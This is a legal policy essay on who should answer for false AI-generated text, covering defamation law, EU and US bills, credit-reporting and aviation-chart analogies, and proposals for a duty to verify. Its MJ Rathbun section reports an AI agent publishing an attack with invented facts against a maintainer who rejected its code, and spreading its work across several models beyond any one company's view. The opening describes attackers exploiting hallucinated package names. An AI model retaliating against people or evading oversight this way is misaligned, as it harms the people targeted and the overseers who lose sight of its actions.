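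Models that write code sometimes invent the same nonexistent software package repeatedly. An attacker can publish malicious code under that name, and programmers who follow a model's suggestion may then install it. Checking only that a package with that name exists would no longer catch the error.

### An agent with an unknown operator

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, the programmer whom Ars Technica later misquoted. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python. He had rejected the agent's code change because the project requires human involvement in new contributions and had reserved this task for beginners.

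The agent responded with an article on its own website. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* dates the article to February 11 and records that it accused Shambaugh of bias and "gatekeeping". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its article. He did not blame the commenters, since checking every claim they read would take an impossible amount of work.

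The agent's operator later contacted Shambaugh but stayed anonymous. The AI Incident Database's copy of a later post, also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), quotes the operator's account. The operator described a "social experiment" in which the agent would fix bugs in scientific software and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported comments from other programmers, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared, but left the agent running for six days afterward.

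The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people operate such agents on their own machines. It switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. Its written instructions included "Don't stand down" and a line about championing free speech, but no instruction to attack people.

The agent may not have acted alone. Willison (2026) points out that a person can easily prompt an agent to do this sort of thing while staying in full control of it. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the article without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. Part of his evidence is the activity record in the third post of The Shamblog's series, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which shows that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours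 in.

### Whom Shambaugh could have sued

Much of the agent's article was opinion, which American defamation law generally protects, but Shambaugh also found invented facts in it. If any of those were defamatory, the operator would be the obvious person to sue. Someone who sets up a program to publish articles, tells it not to ask for guidance and doesn't read the results can't easily argue that they were careful.

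In The Daily Record, the lawyer Benjamin Siders compares AI companies to the keeper of a wild animal, who is responsible if it escapes and hurts somebody. The comparison fits the operator of an agent even better. But the keeper can be liable despite taking every precaution, while *Gertz* restricts liability without fault in American libel law, so the operator's carelessness would still matter.

GitHub, the code-sharing service that hosted the agent's website, would probably have Section 230 protection in America. The model developers could argue that they supplied text to a customer who chose to publish it automatically. Shambaugh also could not tell which model had written the article. Joseph Meadows, another lawyer quoted by The Daily Record, suggests that courts may look at what developers knew or should have known when an AI system acts with little human involvement. That approach is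 harder to apply when an agent uses several models.

Somebody probably had a duty here, so the main problem was finding that person. Shambaugh wrote that there was "zero traceability", but others may be able to identify an operator he couldn't. An American claimant can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order a company such as GitHub to disclose account records. This costs money and may fail if the operator gave false details or ran an open model on a private computer. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account soon became inactive.

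Shambaugh had also worried about what other AI systems would make of the attack. He expected a person who searched for his name to ask him about the article or read the original discussion, but wondered what another agent would do (quoted in jmason.ie, 2026). Within days, Ars Technica published the fabricated quotations. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs, and he guessed that a chatbot could not open the page and invented quotations instead, much as ChatGPT invented a lawsuit in *Walters*.

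The second AI tool did not repeat the agent's accusations, so this was not a case of one system citing another. The case does show how much easier errors are to correct when the publisher is known. Ars Technica withdrew the article, its reporter apologized, and its statement drew more than 1,300 comments. Shambaugh saw this as reputation working as it should, and contrasted it with an agent that had no reputation to lose.

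### Whether the gap is real

The main argument that the gap is real is that each party's defense can be reasonable on its own, so a claimant may lose against all of them. The developer can say that it warned the user, the user that they believed the answer, the syndicator that it trusted the user, and the newspaper that it trusted the syndicator. Reed and colleagues call the wider problem "accountability fragmentation". They add that responsibility for a faulty machine usually depends on what its user could foresee, which is hard to establish when an agent chooses its own methods.

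Second, if a falsehood injures no identifiable person, the people who spread it don't need a defense, because there is usually nobody to sue them.

Skeptics reply that at least one of the defenses usually fails. A republisher is still a publisher, and a freelancer who passes off a chatbot's accusation as reporting has little defense against a private claimant. Dickinson argues that general rules on fault can handle most new technology, citing elevators as an example. Courts applied the ordinary duty of care to them, but legislatures added detailed rules that soon looked odd. In 1901, for example, Minnesota required licensed elevator operators only in cities with more than 50,000 people.

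Dickinson accepts that sometimes nobody may be at fault, as when a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. One option he considers is leaving the law alone, since not everyone who has an accident is entitled to compensation. This is a fair reminder that the law isn't necessarily defective just because a victim has no claim. But the argument is weaker for the reader who preserved her beans badly, because several publishers could have prevented her injury with a simple check.

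Courts have also begun to treat AI summaries as the statements of the companies that produce them. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) describes a "convergence" among German courts in Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, which he sees as reaching the same conclusion through different areas of law. The word somewhat overstates the agreement, since the claimant in Frankfurt lost and Vetrugno's list omits contrary reasoning in Berlin. The Hamm court relied on unfair-competition law in May 2026 and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so Germany's highest civil court may soon address the question.

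Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argue that a company should answer for an AI summary as it would for one written by a person, since otherwise it could escape liability by replacing its writers with software. One of their examples is the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who is suing Google in Ontario over an AI summary that falsely described him as a sex offender.

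They also calculate that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. The true number is probably lower, because the calculation assumes every search produces a summary. They acknowledge that most errors are benign. So although their proposal would make Google answer for the summary about MacIsaac, most wrong summaries would still not harm anyone enough to support a lawsuit.

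Contracts and reputation give companies reason to act on some of those errors. King Features ended its relationship with Buscaglia, and the Sun-Times changed its rules on licensed content, although no court had ordered either to do so. But these pressures begin only after someone notices a mistake, and they have little effect on a website with no established reputation.

The skeptics are mostly right about false accusations against private people, where at least one party usually has a duty of care, but they are much less convincing about dangerous advice and invented facts.

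### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive alongside the revised Product Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. People harmed by an AI system often cannot see how it works, so they may struggle to prove that someone's fault caused the harm. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the AI Liability Directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions.

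The proposal would not have required anyone to verify a statement. A claimant would still have had to show that the defendant had broken some other duty, though the proposal aimed to make such breaches easier to prove. Its powers to order evidence also covered only high-risk systems, which would not normally include a tool for writing news. It might have helped the roofer a little but would have done nothing for readers of an invented book list.

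The Product Liability Directive became law in October 2024, but its proposed companion, the AI Liability Directive, stalled. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that the Parliament's internal-market committee considered the proposal premature and unnecessary. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw it. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes the Commission's reason, "No foreseeable agreement", and notes that the technology industry had been pushing for simpler regulation. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on October 6, 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

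MLex's *AI Liability Directive withdrawal in EU triggers concern over legal gaps* reports that some EU lawmakers worried about the lack of a common framework for civil claims. Claimants must still rely largely on national fault rules, which differ between countries.

### The free-speech objection

A general duty to publish only true statements would be the most direct way to fill the first gap, but free-speech law is a serious obstacle. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals, even though the defendant had knowingly and falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. If the government could not punish that lie under such a broad law, it would have great difficulty punishing a newspaper for an honest mistake in a book list.

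A general duty would also require someone to decide what is true, which is easy for a book title but much harder for a disputed medical treatment or an account of a war. Officials could use that power against their critics. Publishers might also drop true stories they could not prove, which was the *Appleby* court's concern about a duty to verify agency news. Experts at the roundtable described in *Regulating Large Language Models* (2024) generally preferred rules for specific sectors and risks to broad "truthfulness obligations", partly because such obligations would face constitutional challenges.

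Abbas and colleagues counted 71 new laws and policies on harmful online information in 2025, up from 11 in 2016. But courts in Mongolia and India have struck down measures that let authorities judge what is true.

The objection is weaker against narrower duties. Advertisers and lawyers already have to be accurate in ways that other speakers do not. Wachter and colleagues propose a duty only for companies that provide language models, which would have to reduce careless speech but not guarantee that every answer is true. According to PPC Land, the Munich court gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm had produced the disputed opinion and nobody at the company held it. American courts have not settled how much protection generated text deserves.

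A duty to check is also less restrictive than a duty to be right. A food website that compared the chatbot's instruction with an official canning guide would have met the duty to check even if the guide later turned out to be wrong. But the law would still have to specify which texts must be checked and how thoroughly. If those rules were vague, a small website might stop publishing any advice on preserving food, even correct advice.

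## Ways to divide the duty to verify

If a legislature ordered every party in the chain to check AI text, the parties would repeat much of each other's work. The law professor Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose sparks from a train burn $10,000 worth of crops. The railway could have prevented the fire with a $100 spark guard, the farmer only by leaving $2,000 worth of land unplanted. If the railway has to pay for the crops, it will buy the guard.

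Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test in a 1972 article, proposing that courts ask which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them, and to act on that comparison. A judge who holds that party liable does not have to decide how much checking is worthwhile, because liability gives the party a reason to work it out. This is useful for AI text because the cost of checking changes with every new tool.

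### One syndicator or 50 newspapers

Suppose 50 newspapers buy the same article from a syndicator. The article contains one false statement, and a $20 check has a 60% chance of catching it. If every newspaper checks, they spend $1,000 in total, and on average 20 of them still print the falsehood. If only the syndicator checks, it has a 40% chance of missing the falsehood, in which case all 50 newspapers print it. The average is again 20, but the check costs $20 instead of $1,000.

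It can also afford a better check. If a $200 check catches 90% of errors, the average number of newspapers that print a given error falls to five, and the check costs a fifth as much as the 50 separate ones.

Separate checks are more valuable if the newspapers share their findings before anyone prints. If five newspapers check independently, for $100 in total, there is about a 99% chance that at least one catches the error and can warn the others. The real figure would be lower because checkers often miss the same things.

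Verification can cost less at the newspapers than at the syndicator when it depends on local knowledge. Suppose the syndicator sells 50 newspapers a home-repair guide with a different page for each town, and each page describes a local roofer. The syndicator loses its main advantage, because one check no longer protects all 50 newspapers. Its researcher needs $40 in phone calls to confirm each description, but an editor who knows the town can do it equally well for $10. Checking every page would cost the syndicator $2,000 and the newspapers $500 in total.

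This suggests that the syndicator should check what all its customers will print, and each newspaper should check what concerns its own area. The court in *Appleby* rejected a similar distinction between easy and difficult stories because publishers could not predict where a court would draw the line. A contract can divide the duty more precisely, for example by listing the pages the newspaper must check.

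### The Jeppesen chart cases

American courts have sometimes made a company in the middle of a chain pay for errors that began with its source. One such company was Jeppesen, which turns official flight procedures into charts that pilots use when landing. In 1973 a World Airways cargo plane hit a mountain near Cold Bay, Alaska, killing all six people aboard. Jeppesen's chart showed a defective approach procedure that the federal government had designed.

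In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the Ninth Circuit rejected Jeppesen's argument that it should not be strictly liable for republishing a government procedure. Jeppesen had converted the government's text into its own graphic product. Although it could not change the procedure, it could detect errors and ask the government to correct them.

The Second Circuit had also treated Jeppesen's charts as products in *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), after a chart wrongly showed a full instrument landing system at an airport in West Virginia. It reasoned that a mass-market seller can insure against accidents and include the cost in its prices. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the numbers on the chart were correct, but two drawings used different scales without making the difference obvious. An AI summary can mislead readers in much the same way when it compresses an accurate source badly.

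Like Jeppesen, a syndicator packages other people's information, sells the result to many customers who expect to use it without redoing the work, and can question its source before publication. The *Brocklesby* reasoning is also a reason to reject a syndicator's attempt to blame its freelancer, because the syndicator can check a draft even if it can't control how the draft was written.

But pilots use the same chart many times, so the work of checking it is spread over many uses, whereas a chatbot may write an answer that only one person reads. The chart cases also involved deaths, while a false accusation usually harms someone's reputation rather than injuring them physically. And the charts were technical tools; courts are much less willing to treat a book's contents as a product, as in *Winter*.

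### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970 and has since expanded, divides the work more finely. It gives different duties to a bank that tells a credit agency a customer missed a payment, the agency itself, a reseller that combines the agency's file with others, and a landlord who then rejects the customer.

| Party | Rough counterpart for AI text | Main duty |
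|---|---|---|
| Furnisher, such as the bank | A freelancer, or a website that a model searches | Not to supply information it knows or has reasonable cause to believe is inaccurate, and to investigate disputes that an agency forwards |
| Agency that compiles the files | A developer or integrator | To follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy", and to reinvestigate disputed items |
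| Reseller | A syndicator | To decide within five business days whether it caused a disputed error, correct its own errors and pass other disputes to the agency |
| User, such as the landlord | A reader who acts on the text | To tell people when a report contributed to a decision against them, and name the agency |

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a person who disputes an item in their file can normally get a free reinvestigation within 30 days. The reporting agency forwards the dispute to the furnisher, the party that supplied the information, and must then correct or delete anything that is inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify. Individuals can sue a furnisher that fails to investigate a forwarded dispute, but only regulators can enforce the furnisher's general duty to supply accurate information. The Act also limits libel and negligence suits over information that people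 learn about through the Act's disclosures, unless someone supplied it with malice or intent to injure.

These duties have not made credit files reliable. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study of 1,001 consumers, about one in five got an error corrected after disputing it, and about one in twenty had errors that could have made borrowing more expensive. TransUnion also marked people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers after comparing only first and last names. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court let 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses sue over those alerts, but not the 6,332 whose files had stayed with the company.

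### What AI text can borrow from credit reporting

The duty on resellers is the easiest part to copy. A syndicator that receives a complaint could have a few days to check whether it introduced the error. If it did not, it would have to forward the complaint to the writer or the integrator. At present, a victim may have to work out alone where an accusation began.

The rule on unverifiable items would also work for fabrications. When a chatbot invents a fraud finding against the roofer, no furnisher can confirm it, so the developer would have to stop repeating it. But the same rule would be dangerous for journalism, because a corrupt official could use it to force a newspaper to delete a true report that relied on a confidential source.

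The notice that users of credit reports must send would be much harder to copy. A landlord knows whom he has rejected and why, but a homeowner who chooses another roofer has no reason to tell the first one. Credit agencies can also correct the single file they keep on each person, while a model may generate the same accusation in new words.

The Constitution also leaves less room for regulating AI text. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency had wrongly told five subscribers that a building contractor was bankrupt. An employee had confused the contractor with one of its former workers, and the agency had skipped its usual check with the business. The Supreme Court gave the report less protection because it did not involve a matter of public concern. A private chatbot answer about a roofer might be treated similarly, but a news article about a senator would not.

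### Six proposals compared

The table shows the likely effects of six ways to assign the duty. These ways can be combined, and some have many more supporters than others.

| Proposal | Cost | Speech | Small publishers | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the developer | Rewards better models, but may also make the developer pay for users' carelessness | Chatbots may refuse questions about real people | Little new work, but possibly dearer tools | A defendant that can usually pay, without proof of fault |
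| Duty on the first party to publish | One check protects every later copy | Modest if limited to facts that are easy to check | Light for those that buy articles, heavier for those that generate them | Better protection, unless the first publisher is anonymous or has no money |
| Wire-service defense only with a certified check | Low for suppliers that already check | Removes a defense without banning any statement | Can still buy from careful suppliers | More defendants when nobody certified a check |
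| Notice and correction by the developer | Concentrates work on disputed statements | People may try to suppress true statements | Little effect | Fewer repetitions, but no payment for earlier harm |
| A record that travels with the text | Low once software creates it automatically | May expose confidential sources | Need simple, compatible tools | Better evidence, but no compensation |
| Non-delegable duty for publishers | Repeated checks, or insurance against suppliers' mistakes | Publishers may drop true stories they cannot confirm | The heaviest burden | A known defendant for each publication |

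### Strict liability for the developer

A developer can sometimes prevent, with one fix, an error that thousands of users would otherwise each have to catch. The rule against summarizing unopened links, discussed in connection with *Walters*, is an example. Making developers pay for damaging errors would encourage such fixes even when no claimant could prove carelessness. But a developer doesn't know which answers people will publish, and the user can often check those more easily.

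The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, comes closest to this proposal. It would let people sue developers over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product, or a defective and unreasonably dangerous product. Liability on the last ground would be strict, applying even if the developer had taken all possible care. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley asks why parents who can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures a child should not be able to sue an AI company.

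The bill's definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", so the bill covers more than ordinary product liability does. Bexis (2025) criticizes the bill on a drug and device law blog and counts these among its "nontraditional harms". But a false sentence would not automatically prove a defect. A plaintiff who blamed a careless design would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk, which is roughly the evidence Walters lacked. A developer also need not warn of a risk that is open and obvious to ordinary users, and it could argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes.

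The largest obstacle is *Gertz*, which bars states from imposing liability without fault on publishers who defame private individuals. Congress could hardly avoid the First Amendment by calling the same claim product liability. The bill's findings state that the bill would not implicate expressive speech, but a court would have to decide whether that is true of a claim over a defamatory sentence. The claims based on carelessness would be safer because they require fault.

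The bill would do less to encourage verification in the middle of the chain. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system for themselves or others, which would include both a freelancer with a chatbot and a newspaper with a summarizing tool. But deployers would take on a developer's liability only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. A deployer who used a writing tool as its developer intended would not take on that liability, even if nobody checked the result. Ordinary libel law would still apply to what deployers published.

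The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* could make a deployer liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction. The deployer could then seek repayment from the developer. The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waived rights or unreasonably limited liability under it. This might not affect a clause requiring customers to check the output, since such a clause need not limit anyone's rights.

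Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, which would help people who learn late about a false answer. But the bill lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals as able to sue, and does not list companies. Wolf River Electric would apparently have to persuade an attorney general to sue on its behalf, although the bill's headings refer to harm to businesses.

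### Where the federal bills stand

The Senate referred the AI LEAD Act to its Judiciary Committee in September 2025, and the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. A selective tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026), updated on August 3, listed only one enacted federal AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images posted without consent. A 2026 bill in the Maryland General Assembly also included reputational injury in its definition of harm.

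Several other federal proposals became public as drafts. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). A draft from Senate negotiators would combine a duty of care for AI companies with limits on state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

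None of these descriptions mentions a duty to check a particular statement. A general duty of care might lead a court to require better testing, but it would not settle who must look up the roofer's license. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that Democrats, who won both chambers of Congress in November, are preparing more bills on company liability for the next session.

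The nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2026) has published a model bill with a much narrower form of strict liability. It covers catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models and exempts deployers, integrators and distributors. A false accusation against a roofer would fall far below the threshold for catastrophic harm.

### A duty on the first party to publish

The party that first releases a generated text can check it before anyone copies it. OpenAI's argument that users must verify output lends some support to making this check a duty, as does Dan Kennedy's criticism of King Features.

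As first introduced in the New York State Senate, New York's FAIR News Act required a person with authority to approve, reject or change AI-made news to review it before publication. It did not require the reviewer to look anything up. The final version, *Assembly Bill A8962B* (New York State Senate, 2025), has no separate section on human oversight, and its operative sections deal with transparency and enforcement.

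Both chambers passed the bill in June 2026 and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul, according to TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*. She does not appear to have signed or vetoed it by early December. Unions support the bill, but it raises First Amendment concerns, as the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* notes. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* calls the bill's labeling rule "constitutionally suspect" and warns that it would hurt the smallest outlets most.

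That warning would apply more strongly to a duty to verify, because looking up a fact takes longer than adding a label. Small newspapers already publish a larger share of AI text than big ones, so a duty on the first publisher would often fall on them. A narrow duty would be easier to defend. For example, courts could treat a business as negligent if it publishes an AI-generated accusation about a private person without looking for its source. This rule would fit existing libel law and would not cover opinions or disputed theories.

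A duty to verify only accusations would not protect readers from dangerous advice, so a legislature would need a separate rule for subjects such as food preservation. Any duty on the first publisher also would not work well against an anonymous operator like the one behind MJ Rathbun.

### A defense that depends on a certified check

Under this proposal, a newspaper could use the wire-service defense only if its supplier disclosed any AI use and certified that somebody had checked the text. A newspaper without a certificate would not automatically be liable, but it would have to show in some other way that it had been careful.

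No pending bill appears to propose this, and it has no prominent sponsor. The closest existing rule is Florida's requirement that people who file court papers certify their citations. Courts could adopt a version of it without new legislation, because they already ask whether a supplier is reputable and could treat a missing certificate as evidence that the supplier is not.

A supplier's certificate should cover all the copy it sells. If suppliers had to certify only the articles they knew to be AI-made, a syndicator could avoid the duty by not asking its writers whether they used AI. The certificate should also list the specific checks made, because a newspaper can test "We confirmed every named person's job and every direct quotation" but not "we take accuracy seriously". A news agency with a consistent editing process could give one standing certificate for its whole service, so breaking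 news would not have to wait.

Certificates can become a formality, as they can in court. But a newspaper that bought an article because of a false certificate could sue the supplier for its losses, and a newspaper that knew the certificate was false would lose the defense. Newspapers would also have a reason to test a small sample of the articles they buy, since under *Appleby* a publisher already loses protection if it should have doubted its supplier.

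### Notice and correction for developers

Lyrissa Lidsky has raised the possibility of protecting developers that correct false accusations promptly, and Eugene Volokh has discussed a similar system of notice and blocking. Such a system could follow the model of credit reporting. A victim would send evidence, and the developer would have a fixed period to investigate. The developer would then have to block the substance of the accusation as well as the exact words, and tell integrators that use the same model.

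As the Munich court recognized, the duty could not be limited to obvious errors. The duty would also need protection against abuse, since a roofer who really had lost his license might complain to get an accurate answer removed. A false complaint should therefore carry a penalty, and users should be able to challenge a block.

This proposal is most useful for live chatbots and search summaries, where one correction can keep an error from being repeated many times. It does not help a newspaper that has already printed the answer, and it may come too late for a business like Wolf River Electric that has already lost customers.

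New York lawmakers tried a weaker measure after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several of them in 2024. Their bill would have required an on-screen notice that output might be inaccurate, but it would not have required anyone to correct a falsehood. Governor Hochul vetoed it on November 20, 2026, objecting that it also covered artistic and expressive content (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). A correction rule limited to factual claims about real people would avoid that objection.

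### A record of what somebody checked

An editor might note in a verification record that they found a book in a library catalogue on a certain date, or that nobody contacted the person quoted. The next publisher could then check something different instead of repeating the search, which would be especially useful when checkers tend to miss the same errors.

Existing proposals mostly concern where content came from. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 pieces of US and EU legislation on labeling and tracking AI content, seven of which had become law. They found little agreement on goals or methods, and argue that the lack of common standards makes labeling and tracking tools harder to combine. They also think AI companies are unlikely to add disclosures without outside pressure, because disclosures may discourage people from using their products.

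A record of verification would have to pass between different companies' software, survive copying and protect confidential sources. Someone could also fill it in without checking anything. Publishers may hesitate to record a skipped check, since a claimant could use the record against them. A rule that treated a missing record as evidence of carelessness would reduce this problem. But a record doesn't itself require anyone to verify anything, so it works best as support for a certificate or another duty.

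### A non-delegable duty for publishers

Mark Jacob thinks news outlets should carefully review everything published under their brand. Such a duty would resemble the one lawyers have when they sign court filings. The Sun-Times has voluntarily taken a step in this direction by promising that licensed content will meet its editorial standards.

In tort law, someone with a non-delegable duty can sometimes have others do the work. Fifty newspapers with this duty could let the syndicator check an article, but each would be responsible if that check failed. They would probably ask the syndicator to cover their losses or buy insurance. A large newspaper group could negotiate good terms, while a small weekly might stop buying syndicated material.

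This duty gives victims a defendant they can easily identify, because the publisher's name is on the page. In America, however, it would meet the same obstacle as strict liability for developers, because making a newspaper pay for a libel when it had reasonably trusted its supplier would usually amount to liability without fault. English law is freer to impose such a duty.

### The two strongest proposals and "Heat Index"

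The first-publisher duty and the certified check seem the strongest of the six options. Both encourage verification at a point where one check protects many copies, and neither requires courts to punish a publisher that took reasonable care.

"Heat Index" suited a central check because Marco Buscaglia wrote it without a particular city in mind. Only two newspapers are known to have printed it, so a check by King Features would have prevented one duplicate check rather than 49. But King Features could also have asked Buscaglia for his sources before either newspaper received the pages.

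A duty on the first publisher would need a careful definition of that term. Under libel law, Buscaglia published the text when he sent it to King Features. He already accepted that he should have checked it, so placing the duty only on him would have changed little. The duty should fall on the first business that sells or releases a text for publication, which in this case was King Features. If it covered easily checked facts as well as accusations, an editor there would have had to search for 15 book titles, email Mark Ellison and call Cornell.

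Readers would still have had little reason to sue over an invented novel, so this broader duty would need another means of enforcement, such as a contract. The Sun-Times had a measurable loss because it did not charge subscribers for the edition, and it could have claimed that loss from King Features if the sales contract had required a check.

The certified check would matter more if the hammock article had falsely accused Ellison of theft. King Features could have truthfully disclosed that it knew of no AI use, so disclosure alone would not have weakened the newspapers' defense or better protected Ellison. A certificate listing the facts checked would have required King Features to look for evidence of the theft or admit that nobody had.

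If King Features had refused to certify anything, the Sun-Times would have had to review the section itself or give up its best defense. If King Features had given a false certificate, the newspapers could normally have relied on it, and Ellison could have sued King Features. The Sun-Times assumed that its supplier had an editorial process, and a certificate would have replaced that assumption with an enforceable promise. Melissa Bell could have asked for that promise before she approved the deal.
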